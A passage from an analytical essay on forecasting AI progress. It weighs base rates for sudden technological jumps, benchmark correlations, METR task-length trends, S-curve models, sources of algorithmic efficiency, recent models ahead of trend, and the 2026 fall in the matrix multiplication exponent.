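Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that the lengths of bridges have nothing to do with AI. Whether some undiscovered algorithm can reason like a scientist is a fact about computation, and it would be the same if the size of ships had increased more smoothly. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, compares using a general base rate to standing in a bookshop and worrying that it may not sell books because most shops don't.

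In a later discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, the AI researcher Rohin Shah defends the base rate. He argues that if discoveries with an immediate large impact are rare in field after field, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody knows what it is, and that without further information a forecaster should expect it to apply to AI. This is an argument for shared parameters. Bensinger accepts the logic but thinks the evidence is far too weak to make a sudden leap in AI seem absurd.

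If one technology in twenty had made such a leap, Shah would start with the base rate of 5% and adjust his estimate as he learned about the case. He thinks an entirely new physical principle, like the one behind nuclear weapons, would justify a large adjustment, but he sees nothing comparable in AI. Bensinger thinks human intelligence is the relevant precedent, because it has already transformed the world.

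Under Bayes' rule, if a feature of AI is ten times as common among technologies that leap as among those that don't, it raises the probability of a leap from 5% to 34%. If it is only twice as common, the probability rises to just under 10%. Nobody can measure such ratios well from ten events, so people who agree on the base rate can still reach very different conclusions.

Near-term forecasts could in principle settle the matter, but the participants could not agree on a test. The researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested betting on how many of a set of AI performance measures would rise above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky doubted that they could agree on terms, and he also expected most measurable trends to continue in the short run. If both sides expect trends to continue until shortly before a jump, their continuing is not evidence for either side.

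### Whether innovation is equally lumpy in every field

Hanson looks at what he calls the lumpiness of progress, which Bergal (2019), who interviewed him, explains as how much progress depends on a few big improvements rather than a steady series of small ones. In a jump process model, he is claiming that fields share a distribution of jump sizes. He argues that in most fields small innovations provide most of the value, so one AI project is unlikely to leap far ahead of the others.

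Hanson's evidence comes from citations. When researchers divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, they found nearly the same distribution in most disciplines. If important advances get more citations, and a few large advances accounted for an unusual share of progress in AI, then AI citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. Hanson proposed this test in 2018 and predicted that machine learning would look like other fields.

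However, Hanson noted that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. Every field has a best paper, a second-best paper and so on, so if citations depend on rank, different fields' citation curves would match even if the sizes of their advances differed enormously. Hanson thinks this would be a surprising coincidence. Critics added that companies and armies keep some of their most important work secret, so it is never cited.

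A common distribution of advances could also produce sudden changes in ability. Before 1945, many separate improvements brought physicists closer to a nuclear weapon without producing any nuclear explosion. Together they then produced one equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT. Critics suggested that AI might cross a similar threshold when it becomes able to improve itself, and that citations from before that point could not show it. Hanson replied that his opponents were already citing published systems as evidence of lumpiness, above all AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play the board game Go better than any human. He argued that if published results could support their view, they could also count against it. He added that one large advance, like one large earthquake, should hardly change an estimate of the distribution, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

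### Choosing among reference classes

Each side can choose the past cases that support its conclusion, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". When a situation has few close precedents, he recommends reasoning about causes and drawing only loose conclusions. Hanson prefers categories that have already proved useful elsewhere, because he thinks it is too easy to invent a theory for a case nobody has seen.

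*Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several reference classes, weighting them by relevance, and then adjusting the result for what is known about the case. One of its examples is the speed at which a single processor carries out instructions. This had risen for decades, and the trend suggested that it would keep rising, but it stalled around 2004 because engineers could not reduce energy use fast enough. Industry reports had warned of the problem years earlier, but the same series kept giving very optimistic figures for processor speed until 2005, so knowing the cause did not guarantee a good forecast.

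Suppose that a forecaster gives equal weight to three jump intensities drawn from AI Impacts and Sempere, 0.0002, 0.001 and 0.01 a year. The chances of a jump in twenty years are then 0.4%, 2% and 18%, and their average is 6.8%. The highest rate contributes almost 90% of that average, so the result depends mainly on the weight given to that reference class. More data would not settle the choice quickly, because fifty more years without a jump would reduce the weight on the highest rate only from 33% to 24%.

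## AI progress: common movement and jumps

Progress in AI is measured more often than progress in most technologies. Developers release dozens of models a year and test them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Forecasters can use the scores to check whether different AI abilities improve together, and whether they improve along a trend or in jumps.

### How much one factor explains

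A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Principal component analysis summarises such correlations. It finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with each other, this first component's share of the variance is

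share = [1 + (K − 1) × r] / K.

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the share is 81%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar share, 79%, for 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, counting the same model at two effort settings as two configurations. A related method, factor analysis, separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied it to 156 models and ten benchmarks and found a single factor accounting for 75% of the variance.

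Results from other studies vary more widely. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 90% of the variance across 19 models and five benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it explained only about half. That study used a larger and sparser collection of recent benchmarks and had to estimate the missing scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides broad abilities such as language understanding into several distinct skills. Zhu points out that the number of factors a study finds depends partly on its rule for which ones to keep.

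### What release dates contribute

Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose scores on two benchmarks both rise by 1 unit a year, and each model's two scores deviate from the trend independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the models' release dates are spread evenly over four years, the correlation between the benchmarks is 0.84, but among models released within six months of each other it is only 0.08. Epoch AI warns of this problem in its own figures, because some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025 and others only a year or so.

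Zhu and Krakauer both tried to remove this effect by subtracting the trend over time from each benchmark. In Zhu's data, the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% range for the change runs from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5. In Krakauer's data, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Release dates therefore explain some of the common variation but probably not most of it.

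Scores in different fields remain strongly correlated after the adjustment for date, because developers offer large models and small, cheap ones at the same time, and the large ones are better at nearly everything. This correlation does not show that a year of unusually fast progress in mathematics will also be a year of unusually fast progress in, say, office work. To judge that, a forecaster needs the correlation between shocks to the best scores in each field, which none of these studies measures.

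The difference matters for conditional forecasts. If the shocks to two abilities had a correlation of 0.68, knowing one shock would reduce the standard deviation of the other by 27%. If the correlation were 0.3, it would reduce it by less than 5%.

### Whether the correlations will last

Krakauer divided the models into periods and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after September 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason step by step. Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that models are specialising.

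However, the last period contains only four models. Four unrelated benchmarks scored on four models would give a first component of about 60% on average by chance, so the 64% is compatible with almost any degree of correlation. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. When he added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component stayed above 90%, although a growing sample also brings back the effect of release dates.

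Epoch AI's second component, which is based on more data, hints at specialisation. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or carries out office tasks, and negative weights to vision tests and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it, hence the name "Claudiness". The component is only borderline statistically significant, but it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding and computer use.

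Epoch AI uses this result to distinguish two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together only because customers want many abilities and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent one.

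A breakthrough would raise scores in many fields at once in a deep world, but only one score in a contingent world. In a contingent world, the correlations between scores would also last only as long as developers kept spending on every field. A forecaster who still relied on them after developers had begun to specialise would make the same mistake as one who measures a covariance during a metal shortage and assumes it is permanent.

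Zhu's second test gives some idea of how much a single index leaves out. He predicted each model's scores on four benchmarks of paid professional or computer-based work from its scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was statistically clear with linear methods, but the average did better with methods based on decision trees, which fitted worse overall. The predictions for each of the four benchmarks also used the other three, so the test does not show that academic benchmarks alone predict professional work.

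### Is mathematics a preview?

AI has improved very fast at mathematics, and people disagree about whether other fields will follow. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, had expected superintelligence to be most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

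Patel's argument depends on a similarity between mathematics and AI research. Current models do best on well-defined problems, where they combine great persistence with knowledge of many fields. They have shown little sign of posing deep new questions, which mathematicians value because their goal is understanding. AI developers care mainly about whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better. Patel therefore thinks the skills models already have are more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Faster AI research would then speed up progress in every other field.

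He also cites evidence that this has started. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

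Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. If they are right, rapid progress in mathematics mainly shows how far AI can go where a computer can check its work. They also expect the pace of social change to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities, so even a jump in many abilities might have gradual effects.

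Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, takes a position between them. He expects models to surpass people within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI on large clusters of chips. This would make experiments much easier, but he doubts it would make the resulting models dramatically different.

In the terms used for other technologies, Patel claims that mathematics leads AI research and that AI research leads everything else. The first link resembles the one between patent fields, where growth in some fields helped to predict growth in the fields that cited them. But those studies used hundreds of fields, whereas here there is one sequence of events, and its second half is still incomplete. Mathematics and AI research also differ in practice, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, while testing a new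 training method may take weeks of expensive computing.

Benchmark correlations cannot settle the dispute. Benchmarks need answers that can be graded, so the tasks that Kapoor and colleagues consider hardest for AI are the least likely to be included. A common factor across benchmarks may therefore apply only to tasks that are easy to grade. GDPval is a partial exception. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations, in which experienced professionals compare AI output with human work without knowing which is which. In Zhu's data, GDPval and the other economic benchmarks were correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another. This result somewhat favours Patel, but even GDPval's tasks are much better defined than a research career.

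The remaining disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% probability to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. To move from 20% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence only four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it is not.

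### A common scale and the length of tasks

Individual benchmarks are poor measures of a long trend because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their model is

expected score = 1 / [1 + e^(−a(C − D))],

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 2, a model one unit more capable scores 88%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models connect their tests.

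On this scale, GPT-4 (released March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (released August 2025) has 2.65. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. The trend looked linear, although they had built no assumption about time into the scale.

METR uses a more concrete measure, the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Margondai and colleagues report that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. The figure applies mainly to software and research engineering, and a model that succeeds half the time is not very reliable. Tasks that models complete 80% of the time are about four times shorter. If that ratio stays constant, task length at 80% reliability follows the same trend two doublings, or about 14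 months, later. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

Ho and colleagues found that the two measures are closely related:

task length in minutes ≈ e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

An improvement of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies task length by 7.6, doubling it about every four months, which is considerably faster than METR's long-run average. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the best score on its index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The dates suggest a change of slope at about the time of the first reasoning models, not a single jump in level.

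However, part of the apparent acceleration could come from changes in the tests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven models that METR measured on both the original and revised versions of its task set. When task length doubled on the original version, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the revised one, so a trend that doubles every seven months on the original would double every 5.8 months on the revised version for the same AI progress. With so few models, this estimate is uncertain, ranging from 5.0 to 6.9 months. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 models measured on both versions. Epoch AI also added seven benchmarks to its index around July, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026).

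There are also fewer independent results on AI progress than published ones. Costa collected 71 quantitative results, most of them from benchmarks, and 52 of the 71 came from METR's revised task set. If those tasks happen to suit new models unusually well, all 52 results will share the same error.

The forecast ranges are also narrow because they leave almost no room for new shocks, a jump or another change of slope. Ho and colleagues extended their trend from October 2025 to October 2028 and obtained a task length of 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the slope. Three years at 0.45 units a year instead of 0.67 would leave capability 0.66 units lower, which divides task length by 11. Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive and say that it ignores whatever drives the trend.

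### A second S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. They first fitted a single S-curve to the task lengths of 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, came in June 2025.

On such a curve, the inflection point is halfway to the ceiling. By Ho and colleagues' formula, the best models of early June 2025 could handle tasks of about 1.8 hours, so the ceiling would be about 3.6 hours. Later models have passed it. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best model scored 56% on MirrorCode, a test developed with METR. In this test, AI works alone for up to weeks to rebuild real programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Most programs of that kind would take a person far longer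 than 3.6 hours.

Their second model is more useful, because it separates two technologies:

task length = constant × base ability × (1 + constant × reasoning ability).

Base ability comes from larger models and better data, and reasoning ability comes from training models to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first major product of such training. Each ability follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning ability would do so in June 2026, which would mean that gains in reasoning hid a slowdown in base ability.

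The product of several S-curves can easily look like an exponential trend. Suppose three technologies are all improving at a rate of one unit, then level off one after another. The growth rate of their product is the sum of their growth rates, so it falls from three units to two, then one, then zero. Exponential growth continues only if new technologies arrive about as fast as old ones level off.

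The evidence for this decomposition is weak. Ge and colleagues measured the fit in minutes instead of logarithms, so a 10% error on a two-hour task counted 14,400 times as much as a 10% error on a one-minute task, and the early models hardly affected the result. An inflection point is also very hard to estimate before it has happened. Rapid progress in mathematics in autumn 2026 showed no sign of a plateau, but an S-curve climbs fastest around its inflection point, so a few months of progress cannot rule out an inflection in June 2026. Ge and colleagues regard continued exponential growth as plausible and present their model mainly to show how fragile the usual forecasts are.

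If they are broadly right, the forecast depends on how often breakthroughs like reasoning training happen. If one arrives at random every two years on average and drives growth for four years, an average of two are active at any time, and there is a 13.5% chance that none is active and growth pauses. If each drives growth for only two years, the chance of a pause rises to 37%. METR's trend contains perhaps two such breakthroughs, large-scale training and reasoning, so it is weak evidence of how often they happen. If AI speeds up AI research, as Patel expects, the jump intensity will rise and the past frequency will underestimate the future one.

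Bengio and colleagues observe that recent gains have increasingly come from methods applied after initial training, though larger initial training runs still help. They consider a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

### A few innovations or many

The same question applies to efficiency, meaning how much computing a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Forecasts based on this trend are more reliable if it came from thousands of small improvements than if it came from a few large ones.

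Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together, these innovations improved training efficiency by a factor of less than ten. Other published improvements, which they surveyed, added another factor of less than ten. The combined gain was under 100-fold, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

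The researchers found most of the missing gain by varying model size. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. Its advantage grows with the amount of computing, while most other innovations help large and small models about equally. When the results are extrapolated to the largest models, the switch to the transformer and the other innovations together explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of which comes from the switch.

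This counts against the view, put forward in the 2021 debate, that past ideas in AI were small and numerous enough to average out. But one large innovation need not cause a sudden improvement. Suppose a new design starts out as efficient as the old one, and its relative efficiency grows by 60% with every tenfold increase in computing. After a millionfold increase, it is about 17 times as efficient as the old one. Although the idea arrives on a single day, its benefits accumulate as developers build larger models, so it would appear in the record as a steeper slope.

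The transformer may also have arrived less abruptly than its publication date suggests. Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already identified attention, its main component, as a way to process long texts. That earlier work makes the breakthrough easier to explain afterwards, but a forecaster in 2015 could not have inferred from it how valuable the transformer would become.

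The result of Gundlach and colleagues implies that the efficiency trend depends on how fast computing grows as well as on how fast researchers have ideas. If growth in computing slowed, measured algorithmic progress would slow too, even if researchers kept having ideas at the same rate.

### Two models ahead of trend

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

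Seven months is far below the standard AI Impacts used for ships and bridges, where the smallest discontinuities it counted equalled ten years of progress. But AI moves so fast that this standard is almost impossible to meet. Ten years at 0.55 units a year would be 5.5 units, five times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If hacking ability followed the general trend in task length, a model seven months ahead would handle tasks about three times as long as expected, which could matter a great deal to someone defending a network.

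Chance is a possible explanation. Suppose that models' leads and lags relative to the trend on any one ability have a standard deviation of three months. A model then has about a 1% chance of being at least seven months ahead on a given ability. Among 30 independent combinations of model and ability, the chance that at least one is that far ahead is 26%. Epoch AI examined this case because Anthropic had already announced that it was exceptional, so it was not a random draw. Later models will show whether Mythos Preview was a temporary lead, a lasting jump or the start of a steeper trend.

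Seven months is also short compared with the time governments take to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) warns that yearly assessments may be too slow, and recommends tracking many indicators in real time with systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends. An annual review could easily miss a seven-month lead until other developers had caught up.

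*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index. DeepMind attributed this to more computing and investment, and said that AI had not significantly accelerated its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

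If DeepMind is right, Argon was ahead of the trend over time but perhaps not ahead of the trend as a function of compute. This resembles the difference between Moore's law and Wright's law. A burst of investment looks like a shock only if progress is modeled as a function of time. Outsiders can rarely check which account is correct. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit, only seven had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR task length. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026.

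DeepMind's own account is not entirely consistent either. In November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, said that AI's contribution to building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International). Given this and METR's finding about Anthropic, it is uncertain whether AI research has accelerated throughout the industry or mainly at one company.

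### The matrix multiplication exponent

One recent advance is unmistakably a jump, but it concerns mathematics that AI produced and not a score that measures AI. Computers multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, in nearly every scientific and AI calculation. For square tables, with n rows and n columns, the usual method takes about n³ operations. Mathematicians have looked for methods with a lower exponent since 1969, when Volker Strassen reduced it to 2.807. These are the records since 1990:

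| Year | Lowest known exponent |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 2.375477 |
| 2010 | 2.373690 |
| 2012 | 2.372873 |
| 2014 | 2.372864 |
| 2020 | 2.372860 |
| 2022 | 2.371866 |
| 2023 | 2.371552 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 |
| 2026 | 2.25 |

OpenAI published the 2026 method in October. In November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, so the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). Many researchers had expected it to be 2.

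Between 1990 and 2024 the exponent fell by 0.004138, or 0.000122 a year. The fall to 2.25 was 0.121339, or 997 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the two years that had passed since the last record gives a discontinuity of about 995 years, enough to rank fifth among AI Impacts' ten largest.

The figure depends almost entirely on the starting date. From Strassen's result in 1969 to 2024, the exponent fell by an average of 0.0079 a year. At that rate, the 2026 advance equals only 15 years of progress, and the discontinuity is 13 years. Most of the earlier progress came before 1990, so a forecaster who starts the record in 1990 compares the advance with the slowest period.

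The size of the jump would have been hard to predict from the earlier records. The largest of the seven improvements between 1990 and 2024 was 0.0018. If the next one had come from the same distribution, it would have had a one in eight chance of being the largest so far, but it was 68 times as large as the largest of the seven.

A forecaster who knew the mathematics could have done somewhat better. All seven improvements refined the approach behind the 1990 record, and Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall had shown in 2014 that a broad class of such refinements could not bring the exponent below about 2.31. The slow trend would therefore have to stop unless someone found a different approach, which was also the only way to produce a large fall. This made a jump more plausible than the trend suggested, but gave no indication of when it would come.

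Even if AI has improved steadily, it can produce sudden advances in mathematics, including many at once, because a problem goes from unsolved to solved when a solver's ability passes its difficulty. Patel notes that OpenAI's models have settled hundreds of important questions on which experts had spent decades. Progress on those questions may have been nearly independent before 2026, but AI is now a shared shock to all of them. Forecasts using base rates from the earlier period would therefore badly underestimate the chance of several breakthroughs in the same year.

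The exponent describes how the number of operations grows for extremely large matrices and ignores a constant factor, so it can't be used to predict how much faster computers will multiply matrices. If the constants were equal, the new method would need about a third as many operations as the 2024 record for matrices with 10,000 rows. But the record methods since 1990 have such large constants that nobody uses them. Software uses the standard method, arranged to suit the chip, or occasionally Strassen's.

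The new method should therefore be compared with n³. If each of its steps takes c times as long, it is faster only when n^0.75 is greater than c. With a c of 1,000, it would become faster above 10,000 rows, a size that scientists use routinely. With a c of one million, it would need more than 100 million rows, and a single table would take up about 80 million gigabytes. A jump of 995 years on the theoretical measure could save a great deal of computing or none at all, depending on c, which the exponent does not include.
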